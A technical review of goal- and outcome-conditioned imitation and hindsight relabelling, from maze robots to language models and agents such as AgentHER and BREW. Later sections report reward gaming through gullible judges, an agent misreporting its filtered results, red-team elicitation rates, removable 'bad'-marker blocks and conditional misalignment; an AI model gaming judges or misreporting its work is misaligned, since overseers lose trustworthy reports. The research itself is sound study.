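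Zhang and colleagues compared GCSL-NF with GCSL, a weighted version of GCSL, two algorithms that use Hindsight Experience Replay, and a method that learns by contrasting future states with random ones. On five simulated tasks with discrete actions, GCSL-NF matched or beat all of them. Its advantage was clearest when the robot navigated by laser distance readings, and it was the only method that reliably learned to push an object. With continuous actions, GCSL learned a simple reaching task fastest but failed at pushing. GCSL-NF and the contrastive method did about equally well at pushing.

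On a navigation task with an obstacle, GCSL-NF worked best when trained with both errors. The policy got stuck when trained with relabelled goals alone, while it improved slowly with the original goals alone. When both were used, the relabelled goals contributed most of the error early in training, and the original goals became more important later.

Relabelling alone can fail to correct a biased starting policy. Before training, Zhang and colleagues taught each policy to move right, whatever its goal. GCSL, its weighted version and one of the two methods with Hindsight Experience Replay never lost this bias, because relabelling turned every trip to the right into a successful demonstration of reaching somewhere on the right. GCSL-NF and the contrastive method recovered almost completely. In another test, the goals moved to the opposite room of a four-room building after 20,000 episodes.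 GCSL-NF returned to its earlier performance, but weighted GCSL did not.

Negative feedback does not automatically remove the averaging problem, though. When 90% of the slipping robot's orders are for the kitchen, most of the relabelled examples of reaching the office still show a left turn. But trips originally ordered to the office usually succeed after a right turn and fail after a left turn, which is evidence for turning right. The turn GCSL-NF learns depends on how strongly training weights each kind of evidence. The learned similarity can also wrongly count a failed trip as a near miss when laser readings look alike in unrelated places.

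## 2022–2026: joining parts of different trajectories

The delivery robot's log contains both halves of a route that earns 9 from the street door, but on different trips. Researchers call the ability to join them *stitching*. Bellman backups do this automatically because they value each step by the best continuation found anywhere in the log.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues reduce the problem to two-step episodes with three states, here called A, B and C. Some logged episodes start at A. Their first action is random and leads to C half the time, but the action at C is always a bad one that earns nothing. The other episodes start at B, move to C and end with a good action that earns 1. The environment is deterministic and the log is unlimited, so neither luck nor a shortage of data plays any part.

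When the policy starts at A, dynamic programming gives moving to C a value of 1, because C itself has a value of 1. Return conditioning is undefined for a target of 1 at A, because no logged episode from A returned 1 and the formula for the action probabilities becomes zero divided by zero. The user can request only a return of 0 at A, and a policy given that target always gets 0. Half the time it moves to C, where its target is still 0, and takes the bad action, as did every logged episode that returned 0 from C.

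If the user raised the target to 1 on arrival at C, the policy would take the good action there and succeed half the time overall. Raising the target breaks the usual rule that it changes only by the reward received, and doesn't make the policy choose C more often at the first step. It also fails completely for a policy conditioned on its whole history, since no logged episode that went from A to C earned 1.

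### Stitch-easy and stitch-hard

A neural network might still stitch trajectories together by extrapolating. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to get around a wall to a goal and was rewarded only there. Some trajectories in their "stitch-easy" log start where the test starts and move upwards, past the turning that leads to the goal. The others start on the left and go to the goal.

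On this log, the small RvS network did almost as well as the value learners and better than filtered cloning, while Decision Transformer failed completely. Decision Transformer's input includes the steps that led to the current position. Those steps matched the logged trajectories from the test's starting region, which all continue to the top, so the network kept going up. RvS receives only the current position and the requested return. Where the two kinds of trajectory meet, the examples with a high return all led to the goal.

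The "stitch-hard" log adds trajectories that leave the starting region to the right. On this log, RvS did no better than filtered cloning. It had succeeded on the easy log because it copied the only behaviour available at the start, which happened to lead to the correct place, not because it was asked for a high return. The value learner TD3+BC also performed poorly on the hard log, so learning values does not guarantee success either.

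In 2021, Chen and colleagues suggested that a history helps Decision Transformer on Atari because the model can use it to identify which of many policies it is imitating. This ability becomes a handicap when the best route switches from one policy's behaviour to another's.

### Start and goal pairs that never occur together

Conditioning on goals has the same problem as conditioning on returns. In *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) note that people use "stitching" for several abilities. It can mean preferring a rare short route to a common long one, or improving repeatedly on the policy that gathered the data. The paper studies a narrower ability, finding a path between two states that never occur in the same trajectory.

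Their example has five numbered states. One logged policy always travels from 2 through 3 to 5, and another always travels from 1 through 3 to 4. The log therefore never pairs a start at 2 with a goal of 4, however many trajectories it contains. Yet a cloned policy ignores which states it visited earlier, so at 3 it would go to either 4 or 5, and it would get from 2 to 4 half the time.

The pair is missing because the log mixes policies. If a single policy without memory had produced the log, it would sometimes have crossed from one route to the other, and the pair would have appeared. Ghugare and colleagues show that the cloned policy visits each state as often as the mixture does, but reaches different goals from that state. Supervised learning can be expected to predict well only on inputs drawn from the training distribution, where the pair of 2 and 4 has zero probability. More data of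 the same kind doesn't change that. A larger network can fit the existing pairs more closely, but the training objective doesn't specify what it should do with the missing one.

Ghugare and colleagues also examined the D4RL mazes, designed partly to test stitching, and found that most of the test pairs of start and goal already occur in the logs. Many of the routes RvS needed on AntMaze may therefore have been in the data, which could explain why it did so well there with goals as labels. Emmons and colleagues had credited the similarity of behaviour in neighbouring places.

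Ghugare and colleagues therefore collected new logs in the same mazes. Each data-gathering policy stays in its own region, the regions overlap only slightly, and every test starts in one region and ends in another. RvS and Decision Transformer, which was given goals here instead of returns, both did poorly. Training Decision Transformer on 10 million steps, ten times as many as before, barely improved its average on the point mazes, and adding layers had no effect.

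The policies did succeed occasionally, and a smaller experiment suggests why. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten copies of Decision Transformer on a five-state problem, changing only the random seed, and tested whether each could get from state 1 to state 4. Three succeeded because they had learned to go up from state 1 regardless of the goal. The other seven had learned to go right in every state when the goal was 4, which also fit the log but led them to fail. When the researchers changed the log so that the correct action at state 1 depended on the goal, all ten failed. On a slightly larger problem, the same kind of change reduced the number of successful copies from ten to none.

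### Swapping goals where trajectories meet

If the trouble is missing pairs, one remedy is to create them. Ghugare and colleagues add a second round of relabelling to ordinary goal-conditioned imitation:

1. Before training, sort all the logged states into clusters of nearby states.
2. Draw a state, its action and a later state g from the same trajectory, as usual.
3. Half the time, pick a random logged state w from the same cluster as g. It will often belong to a different trajectory.
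4. Replace g with a state that came after w in w's own trajectory.
5. Train the policy to predict the original action for the new goal.

Suppose the program samples the delivery robot's first action on trip 1, with the hall as its goal. The robot was also in the hall on trip 2 and went on to the office. The program can therefore change the goal to the office, which produces the example the log lacked, in which the robot walks from the door to the hall to reach the office.

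Ghugare and colleagues prove that the new goals approximately match those of a policy that switches once from one logged behaviour to another, provided that nearby states are about equally easy to reach. The method needs no value function and adds about five lines of code. It raised RvS's success rate on five of the six new maze tasks. It also improved RvS on all four tasks with images as input, and Decision Transformer on three of them. In one image task, the agent can collect two keys worth 1 each. Every logged trajectory collects only one key, but the agent is tested with a target return of 2.

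The distance measure is unreliable near walls. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates, so the program may join trajectories that never meet. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that a policy trained this way often tried to go through walls. The swap also doesn't check the quality of the first half, so a logged detour to the hall becomes a demonstration of how to reach the office, just as the direct route does.

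### Changing the returns or the history

Other fixes leave the pairs unchanged and change what the policy receives. Q-learning Decision Transformer does all its stitching before the transformer begins training. It first learns an optimal Q-function and then uses it to relabel the returns in the log, as described in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). For the delivery robot, the label for walking from the door to the hall would rise from 1 to 9, so the user could ask for 9 at the door and get the right action.

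Elastic Decision Transformer shortens or lengthens the history during an episode, so it can discard past steps that would keep it on a poor trajectory. This addresses the failure on stitch-easy, where the history kept Decision Transformer on its original route. It does not obviously help on stitch-hard, where the policy must also choose the right direction at the start.

The scores are consistent with that. On the six D4RL AntMaze logs, Lei and colleagues list almost the same average for Elastic Decision Transformer as for the original Decision Transformer. Relabelling the returns helped more in a different set of mazes, Maze2d, for which Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected published results in *QHyer*. Q-learning Decision Transformer, which relabels returns, scored 57.3 in the small maze and 13.3 in the medium one, compared with 31.0 and 8.2 for the original. But CQL, which uses its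 learned values to train the policy directly, scored 94.7 and 41.8. Evidently, converting values into labels for a transformer can lose much of the performance a value learner could achieve.

### Asking for the best return at every state

Liu and colleagues propose a simpler change, which they call reinforced return-conditioned supervised learning, or R²CSL. It trains the usual policy and changes only the request:

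1. Train a return-conditioned policy on the log.
2. Train a second model to estimate f*(s, h), the highest return-to-go in the log from state s at step h.
3. At each step of a new episode, estimate f* for the current state and request that return.

The target no longer has to fall by the reward received. When the robot is in the hall, it sets its target to 10 and delivers to the office, regardless of its target at the door. In the three-state example, the policy still moves from A to C only half the time, but when it reaches C it sets its target to 1 and takes the good action, which raises its success rate from 0 to 50%.

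Liu and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments and with perfect models, this policy does at least as well as return conditioning with any of the usual targets the log supports. With a limited log, the error bound has the same form as Brandfonbrener's but depends on the return coverage of f*.

Even with this guarantee, the policy can still miss the best route. At the street door, the highest logged return-to-go is 5, from the trip to the yard. The robot requests 5, delivers to the yard and never reaches the hall, where it could have requested 10.

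Liu and colleagues deal with this in an extended version that relabels the log before training. A pass works backwards through each trajectory and replaces the return-to-go g at step h with

new g(h) = max(r(h) + f*(s(h+1), h+1), r(h) + new g(h+1))

where r(h) is the reward at that step and f* comes from the previous pass. For the door on trips 1 and 4, the first term is −1 + 10 = 9 and the second is −1 + 2 = 1, so the label becomes 9. The robot then requests 9 at the door, walks to the hall, requests 10 and delivers to the office. One pass also solves the three-state example. For episodes of H steps in a deterministic environment, Liu and colleagues prove that H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions covered by the log.

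In a small problem the program can look up f* in a table, but a robot rarely visits the same state twice. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate f* with *quantile regression*. With α = 0.99, the network learns to predict a return that 99% of the logged returns from similar states do not exceed. They compare this with *expectile regression*, which fits a kind of average that gives more weight to high returns. Such an average can fall between the returns in the log, and the policy is then given a target return for which it has no examples.

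The right setting of α depends on how rare the good trajectories are. If the best return has a probability of at least c from every state, quantile regression finds it with enough data when α is above 1 − c/2. This holds in deterministic environments where different actions never lead to the same return. In a maze much like stitch-easy, where 10% of the trajectories led to the goal, an α of 0.95 worked and 0.85 did not. When only 1% led to the goal, the researchers had to use 0.99. The user therefore has to choose α instead of a return.

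On the nine D4RL locomotion logs, R²CSL with a small network averaged 66.9, while RvS with the same three relative targets on every log averaged between 54.5 and 58.2. Emmons and colleagues had reached 71.7 with RvS by tuning the target for each log, so this comparison shows the value of an automatic target more than that of stitching.

AntMaze is a harder test. In the medium-sized maze, the small-network version scored below 1 and the transformer version no more than 3.4. Asking for the best return at each state does not help much if no logged trajectory goes from the early states of a good route to a reward. When Liu and colleagues added a Q-function learned by dynamic programming to the policy's training, the score on one of the two logs rose to about 50.

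Requesting the highest logged return also worsens the problem of luck, because that return may come from a risky action that rarely pays off. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in random environments.

### Conditioning on the chance of reaching the goal

A return-to-go records how one trajectory turned out, so a state shared by a successful and a failed trajectory gets two different labels. A Q-value estimates how well an action will turn out based on all the trajectories that took it, which makes it more useful for deciding when to switch from one trajectory to another.

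Lei, Zhuang and colleagues use such values in GCReinSL, short for goal-conditioned reinforced supervised learning. Here Q(s, a, g) is the discounted probability that the logged behaviour reaches goal g after taking action a in state s. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a generative model, a conditional variational autoencoder, to predict which later states follow each state and action in the log. The probability it gives to g is the estimate of Q(s, a, g).
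2. Add this estimate to each training example, so that the policy learns π(a | s, g, Q).
3. Use expectile regression to estimate the highest Q among the logged actions for each state and goal.
4. During an episode, estimate the highest Q for the current state and goal, give it to the policy, carry out the action and repeat.

The method uses no Bellman backup. In the paper's example, one trajectory goes from s0 through s2 to s3, and another goes from s1 through s2 to the goal. Lei and colleagues give the move from s0 to s2 a 1/2 probability of leading to the goal, so asking for 1/2 selects that move.

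This is correct for a cloned policy that picks either continuation at s2. But the generative model trains on pairs from the same trajectory, and s0 never occurs in the same trajectory as the goal. A model that fitted those pairs perfectly would therefore give a probability of 0 for reaching the goal from s0. The value estimate now has the problem that Ghugare and colleagues identified in the policy, and the method works only if the generative model generalises to pairs that never occur in the same trajectory.

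In practice it often seems to. On all of the point and ant mazes that Ghugare and colleagues built, GCReinSL improved both RvS and Decision Transformer and did better than swapping goals. A version for returns also did well on the D4RL AntMaze logs. These are averages over six logs, using each method's best score during training:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.1 |
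| Elastic Decision Transformer | 21.1 |
| GCReinSL | 52.7 |
| CQL | 61.9 |
| IQL | 72.0 |

QHyer (2026) keeps the same plan but changes two components. It estimates Q with a *normalising flow*, a reversible network that can calculate the probability of a goal exactly, whereas the autoencoder approximates it. It also combines attention with Mamba, a network that compresses the past into a running summary and learns how quickly to discard old information. On one AntMaze log, the return label helped distinguish good steps from bad ones for 25% of the state-action pairs, while the Q-values did so for 92%.

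Lei and colleagues report an average of 80.6 for QHyer on the six AntMaze logs and 63.0 for IQL, though their IQL figures come from a different source than those in the table above. But they also list 62.3 for Decision Mamba, which still uses return labels and replaces the transformer's attention with Mamba. Changing the network was apparently enough to triple Decision Transformer's score. Most of the required routes already occur in these logs, so a high score on them is weak evidence of stitching.

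QHyer's theoretical guarantee defines the best value at a state and action as the highest that any single logged trajectory through them achieves, much as Liu and colleagues define f*. If no logged trajectory from the start reaches the goal, that value is 0 for every action there. The theorem then does not identify which action to take, so it leaves open whether QHyer can reach the goal by joining parts of different trajectories.

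### Cloning and value learning on OGBench

For a broader comparison, the table below averages OGBench success rates, in per cent, from the QHyer study. *Play* logs come from scripted experts whose actions depend on what they did earlier, and *noisy* logs come from experts whose actions depend only on the current state, with random noise added. GCIQL is a version of IQL trained on relabelled goals, and HIQL plans through intermediate goals.

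| Tasks | Goal-conditioned cloning | HIQL | GCIQL | QHyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, play (4 tasks) | 2.0 | 6.0 | 27.8 | 38.0 |
| Cubes, noisy (4 tasks) | 2.5 | 11.3 | 31.0 | 36.3 |
| Scene, play | 5 | 38 | 51 | 53 |
| Scene, noisy | 1 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| Puzzles, noisy (4 tasks) | 0.3 | 18.5 | 40.0 | 43.0 |

Plain goal-conditioned cloning scores far below relabelled value learning in every row. QHyer, an imitation method that adds Q-values as labels and uses a better network, scores slightly above GCIQL in most rows. SAW, another value-based method, beat QHyer on the scene task with play data, 58% to 53%. With camera images as input, QHyer reached 96% on that task, while the best value-based method reached 62% and cloning 12%. Lei and colleagues list noisy logs with images as QHyer's main weakness, because estimating probabilities from pixels is difficult.

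QHyer's results also vary widely between tasks, which its averages don't show. On the play logs, it succeeded 84% of the time on the easiest cube task but only 2% on the hardest. Part of its lead comes from its network, which combines attention with Mamba. On that easiest task, the same Q-labels gave 74% success with attention alone, 80% with Mamba alone and 84% with both.

The low scores for cloning partly reflect how the benchmark defines goals. Vélez García and colleagues roughly tripled cloning's success rate on the simplest cube task by allowing goals that omit irrelevant variables, without using a value function or stitching. The tasks in the table are deterministic, so the results don't show how well Q-labelled imitation would handle the random teleporters elsewhere in OGBench.

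### Is this value learning under another name?

Emmons and colleagues used imitation largely to avoid the complications of value learning. Most of the repairs bring some value learning back, so a sceptic could say that they succeed only by abandoning the original idea. Whether that criticism is fair depends on which parts of value learning a method uses.

| Method | How information passes between trajectories | Learns values | Uses Bellman backups |
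|---|---|---|---|
| Goal swapping | nearby states exchange their later goals | no | no |
| Q-learning Decision Transformer | learned values replace returns | yes | yes |
| R²CSL, basic | all trajectories through a state share one request | highest logged return | no |
| R²CSL, relabelled | labels include the best continuation from other trajectories | yes | in effect |
| GCReinSL and QHyer | a generative model predicts later states | yes | no |
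| Value-Guided Decision Transformer | learned values guide training and action choice | yes | yes |

The objection clearly applies to *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues), which trains a Q-function with multi-step Bellman backups. The method weights the imitation loss by the Q-function's advantages and adds a term that favours actions with high Q-values. During an episode, the transformer generates one action for each of several requested returns. The method then looks a few steps ahead and uses the Q-function to choose among these actions, so the requested return only helps to generate candidates.

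It also applies to the relabelled version of R²CSL. Liu and colleagues distinguish their formula from a Bellman equation because a Bellman equation uses the optimal value of the next state, which is unknown at first, while their formula uses a return already available from the previous pass. But ordinary dynamic programming also starts with provisional values and improves them pass by pass. In a deterministic environment, the relabelling does the same for logged actions, starting from the best logged returns, so it can reach the same optimum.

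GCReinSL and QHyer arguably differ more from conventional Q-learning, because they fit Q to what happened later in each trajectory and never train it on its own estimates. This prevents an error at one state from spreading backwards through repeated backups, which is the reason Lei and colleagues give for avoiding backups in long tasks. The policy also still learns by predicting logged actions, so the maximum in a backup cannot select an untried action that a network has overvalued.

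The drawback of these methods is that their Q-values estimate the outcome of continuing the logged behaviour, so choosing the highest one amounts to a single round of improvement. Repeated Bellman backups can estimate the outcome of making good decisions at every later step. On a route with several junctions, the logged behaviour may almost never take the right turning at all of them, and the estimated value of the first correct step will then be close to zero.

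Goal swapping is closest to the original method because it changes only the labels. But the user must supply a distance measure that accounts for walls, and an estimate of how many steps separate two states, such as Kaelbling's 1993 table of distances, is already close to a value function.

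## 2023–2026: relabelling the outputs of language models and their agents

Any text can serve as a label for a language model's output. In 2023 researchers tried new instructions, reviewers' comments and markers that mean "good". The text so far is the state, the next token is the action and a finished answer is a trajectory. When a model only writes text, the environment is deterministic because adding a token has only one possible result, but whoever judges the answer may be inconsistent or wrong.

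### Rewriting the instruction to fit the answer

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea of Hindsight Experience Replay to instructions. If a model is told to count the fruits in a list correctly and gives the wrong number, it has failed, but the same output would be a success had the instruction been to answer incorrectly.

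Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) alternates between two phases. In the first, the model answers a batch of questions, with enough randomness to produce varied answers. In the second, a script checks each answer against the known solution and rewrites the instruction so that the answer follows it, and the model trains to give that answer under the new instruction. An extra term in the loss makes each answer less likely for the other questions and instructions in the batch, which discourages the model from ignoring the instruction.

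On 12 reasoning tasks with a small model, HIR averaged 67.7%, compared with 56.2% for imitating only the correct answers and 34.7% for PPO. Three of the 12 tasks account for about three quarters of the lead over imitating correct answers. Removing HIR's term for keeping answers varied cut its accuracy on a logic task from 91.7% to 48.3%, so the comparison between methods does not isolate the effect of relabelling.

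These labels record only whether the answer was right, which makes HIR similar to conditioning on success. Later methods for agents have a language model write a specific new instruction for each failed attempt.

### Comments as labels

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put two answers to the same question in one training example, with "Bad" before the answer people liked less and "Good" before the one they preferred. The model learns to predict the answers but not the feedback words. Training also hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random so the model cannot simply copy the first answer. After training, the user adds "Good" to the prompt to ask for the preferred kind of answer.

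Liu and colleagues hired 75 people to compare summaries. The raters preferred the Chain of Hindsight summary 45.3% of the time and the summary from a model trained by reinforcement learning with human feedback 30.8% of the time; the rest were ties. They also preferred Chain of Hindsight, by 42.3% to 29.6%, to a model trained with one feedback label per answer, the closest counterpart of Decision Transformer. Training on a worse answer next to a better one therefore seems to help more than training on single labelled answers.

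The feedback in those experiments came from fixed templates. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, condition on free-form comments instead. Their policy learns to produce the logged answer o from the question x and a comment c on that answer. With perfect training it becomes

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · P(c | x, o)

where π_ref is the model that wrote the answers. This is the same reweighting as for returns, with a comment in place of the return.

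In the experiments, another language model wrote the comments. Training on a fixed log raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five maths benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from imitating only correct answers. Luo and colleagues then asked the model for answers that would earn praise, collected new comments on those answers, retrained the model and repeated the cycle. This raised the average to 38.7%, so most of the improvement came from collecting new data. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question, reached 38.4%.

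The model followed the requested comment closely. On one set of 500 maths problems, it scored 68.5% when asked for an answer that would earn full praise, but 53.9% when the requested comment described a correct answer with superfluous code. A model asked for a certain comment also reproduces whatever usually accompanies that comment in the log, which in this case may have included more mistakes.

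Repeated requests can also have side effects. When the requested comments praised concise answers, the answers became shorter over time and training became unstable. Removing comments about length fixed this.

### Marking pretraining text as good or bad

The third approach uses labels during *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) automatically scored every sentence or line of code, then put a "good" marker before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned to predict the text and the markers together. To generate text, the user starts the output with the "good" marker. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that the program also sets the probability of the "bad"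 marker to zero, so that the model cannot produce it and switch to bad text.

This is return conditioning with only two possible returns. Korbak and colleagues tested it on offensive text, personal information and badly formatted code. The models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the markers.

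Filtering out the bad documents also worked well and did best on code formatting. But on two of the three problems, it left the model's predictions furthest from those of a much more capable model, a distance Korbak and colleagues used as a rough measure of lost ability. Marking an offensive page instead of removing it lets the model still learn grammar and facts from it. Marking also worked better when it started earlier. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 when feedback covered all of pretraining, 0.0018 when it covered roughly the second half and 0.0023 when it covered only about the last tenth.

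In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues extended this approach to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful training passages, with a 5% chance at each token according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). During generation, the program keeps several possible continuations and drops those after which the model predicts the warning tag with high probability. The method thus uses what the model learned about bad text to detect it, rather than only asking for good text.

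The full package reduced the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. It also includes filtered data, harmful pages rewritten as educational material and examples of refusals, so this figure does not measure the effect of the tags alone. Maini and colleagues report that the model refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

### AgentHER: a new task for a failed run

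An *agent* is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as opening web pages or calling software tools. A failed run can contain a lot of correct work, but developers usually discard it. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, keeps the actions as they are and gives the run a new task that it did complete. The method has four stages:

1. **Classify the failure.** A program or language model identifies what went wrong and how serious it was. It discards crashed runs, as well as those with major errors such as invented observations.
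2. **Extract the outcome.** It lists what the agent actually found or did, using only evidence from the run.
3. **Relabel and verify.** One language model writes a task that the run would satisfy and gives a confidence score. A second model, from a different developer, checks the task against the full run. If either score is too low, the first model tries again, up to three attempts in all.
4. **Package the data.** The program turns each accepted pair into training examples. Some are for plain imitation. Others train the model to find the run more likely under the new task than under the original one, so the missed goal also provides evidence.

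The published algorithm makes an exception to the two-model rule. If no attempt passes both checks, it can keep a task without the second model's approval, as long as the first model's confidence was at least 80% of the required level.

One of Ding's examples shows how the process works and how it can go wrong. A user asked for their open issues in a software project, with labels, but only the issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, with labels and dates. It then filtered for issues updated *within* the last 30 days, which left eight, and reported that all eight were recent and that there were no old ones.

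The first stage classified this as a minor failure to meet a constraint, because no issue was old enough. The new task was to list all the user's open issues, with labels and dates. The two models accepted it with confidence scores of 0.86 and 0.91, because the run had retrieved all 11 issues.

But the agent's final answer mentions only eight issues. Imitating this run would teach a model to apply an unnecessary filter and leave out three issues when asked for every issue. Those three were probably the old issues the user originally wanted. Both models missed the mistake, apparently because the required information was somewhere in the run.

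### How much AgentHER helps

Ding deliberately chose a weak model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to generate the runs. WebArena, which simulates websites, supplied 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs, and ToolBench, which tests the use of online software tools, supplied 5,000 failed and 2,000 successful ones. The four stages together rejected 28.5% of the WebArena failures and 24.5% of the ToolBench failures, counting both the runs discarded in the first stage and those for which no new task was accepted. Relabelling the 3,000 WebArena runs cost about $3.

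The table gives success rates in per cent on tasks not used to collect the data. Agent Workflow Memory, the strongest competing method, extracts reusable procedures from successful runs.

| Model and benchmark | No extra training | Failures with original tasks | Successes only | Agent Workflow Memory | AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, WebArena | 13.7 | 18.0 | 22.3 | 25.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebArena | 8.2 | 13.9 | 17.8 | 22.4 | 26.5 |
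| GPT-4o, ToolBench | 53.2 | 61.4 | 67.8 | 72.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolBench | 44.6 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 66.4 | 72.6 |

Training on failed runs improved the models even when the runs were labelled with their original, unmet tasks, perhaps by teaching the models how to operate the websites and tools. On WebArena, the smaller model scored 20.4% when trained on successes plus failures labelled with random tasks, compared with 17.8% when trained on successes alone. About 2.6 points of AgentHER's 8.7-point gain over successes alone may therefore not depend on the new tasks being correct.

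Runs that were incomplete or missed a constraint helped most, while those that ended in a tool error helped little. Repeating the procedure with the improved model's own failures raised the success rate from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%. The share of failures that became training data fell from 71.5% to 66.0% over the same rounds, which suggests that better agents leave fewer failures that are easy to relabel.

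### Testing the new task

Unlike AgentHER, BREW checks whether an agent given the new task can complete it. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a new task for a failed run, and the agent then attempts that task. About half of the failed runs become successful this way. A second run can expose a badly written task, but it can also fail because the agent is unreliable, and it still has to be graded.

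In BREW, one language model extracts lessons from the agent's runs, and another organises them into short documents, such as one on how to export a file in a particular program. A search procedure then tries different versions of each document and keeps those that are easy to find and improve the agent's results. During later tasks, the agent receives the most relevant documents in its prompt, without being retrained.

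With one pair of models, BREW raised the success rate on desktop computer tasks from 53.3% to 61.7%. It also raised scores from 56.6% to 62.5% on conversations that require tools and from 44.3% to 48.5% on spreadsheets. These figures are for the whole system, including lessons from successful runs. Two other memory systems reduced performance on the desktop tasks, so storing past experience does not always help. A person can read and correct a false lesson in BREW, which is much harder once training has changed a model's weights.

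### Relabelling a robot's failures during training

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* uses new instructions during a robot's training. It builds on GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same instruction and provides no learning signal when they all fail, because they all get the same reward.

The method picks one failed attempt from such a group and has a vision-language model write an instruction that matches what the robot did. If the robot was supposed to put a green container in a bowl but put some tape there, the new instruction is to put the tape in the bowl. The vision-language model then judges every attempt in the group against this instruction, so some may count as successes and others as failures. Training uses both the original and the new instructions.

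A policy trained this way learned to close a simulated microwave, although it never succeeded at first, while the success rate with plain GRPO stayed at zero. On a physical robot, the success rate at putting the green container in the bowl rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO.

The researchers also adapted HIR, which imitates the relabelled attempts, to one set of simulated tasks. After 20 training steps, HIR succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method. Unlike HIR, their method keeps the reward for the original task and also learns from attempts that fail the new instruction.

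### When a label is false or too easy

In the agent and robot methods above, the label is a model's judgement, whereas in a maze a program can check the robot's coordinates to see which goal it reached. In the formula for comments, P(c | x, o) is the probability that the judge makes comment c, whether or not the comment is true, so a policy asked for praise learns to produce whatever the judge praises.

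Consistent mistakes teach a specific bad habit rather than just weakening the training signal as random mistakes do. For example, if a judge always believes an agent's statement that it has finished, imitation will favour agents that make this statement. Luo and colleagues therefore require feedback to be non-deceptive. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a related problem, that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

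Ding measured how often AgentHER's labels were false by having three people examine a sample of accepted WebArena pairs. The table shows how different checks affected the share of false labels and the smaller model's success rate.

| Check | False labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| The same model twice | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| One model | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |

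The 2.9% is only 4 false labels among 137 pairs, so the true rate could easily be a few points higher. Strict checks also discard useful data. People judged that 38.7% of the sampled WebArena pairs that failed the confidence filter were valid.

The share of false labels also depends on how many of the proposed tasks fit their runs. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the tasks that fit and 20% of those that don't. If 900 out of 1,000 proposed tasks fit, the judge accepts 810 good ones and 20 bad ones, so 2.4% of the labels are false. If only 100 fit, it accepts 90 good ones and 180 bad ones, so two thirds are false. A judge that works well on simple failures may therefore be unreliable on harder ones if fewer of the proposed tasks fit.

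False labels can do far more damage when they provide the only useful training signal. In the microwave task, shuffling the new instructions between groups while keeping everything else the same cut the success rate from 94% to 0%. AgentHER's random tasks did much less harm, probably because the training data still included 500 genuine successes.

A label can also be accurate but describe an easier task than the original. In another of Ding's examples, a user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that served vegan food and was open late on Sundays. The agent found no such restaurant, and the new task was to find the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The relabelled log is a valid demonstration of that search, but it does not show how to meet the harder constraints. Ding's instructions to the relabelling model require the new task to be as complex as the original,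 but they evidently do not prevent such cases.

In robotics, an easy label may describe something the robot did by accident. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* lets the vision-language model answer "Nothing" if the robot did not touch any object, and "unsure" if the model can't determine whether an attempt succeeded. Removing either option reduced the benefit of relabelling.

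Another solution is to give doubtful labels less weight. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026), a model writes directions for the route a simulated robot actually took, including its wrong turns. A separate program scores how well the directions match the images from the route, focusing on landmarks. If the directions mention a piano and none of the images resemble one, the score falls and the example counts for less. This check can catch an invented object but may miss a mistake about the order of the turns.

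### What was marked bad stays in the model

Outcome-conditioned imitation trains a model to produce bad outcomes as well as good ones. This usually wastes capacity in a robot, but it can be a safety problem in a language model, because someone may deliberately request a bad outcome.

Luo and colleagues trained a maths model that became much better at giving wrong answers on request. When they requested an answer that would be criticised as incoherent and incomplete, its accuracy fell to 17.1%, far below the 63.8% it had before training. The model could still give good answers after learning from bad ones.

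Korbak and colleagues provide evidence in favour of marking. They had another language model search over ten rounds for prompts that would elicit bad text. For offensive text and personal information, the marked models still scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones. However, their scores kept getting worse with each round, with no sign of levelling off. The same happened to models trained on data with the bad text removed.

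Blocking the "bad" marker stops the model from producing it, but anyone with full control of the model can remove the block and supply the marker. An accidental cue may also trigger the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples, such as code with security flaws. Such training can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

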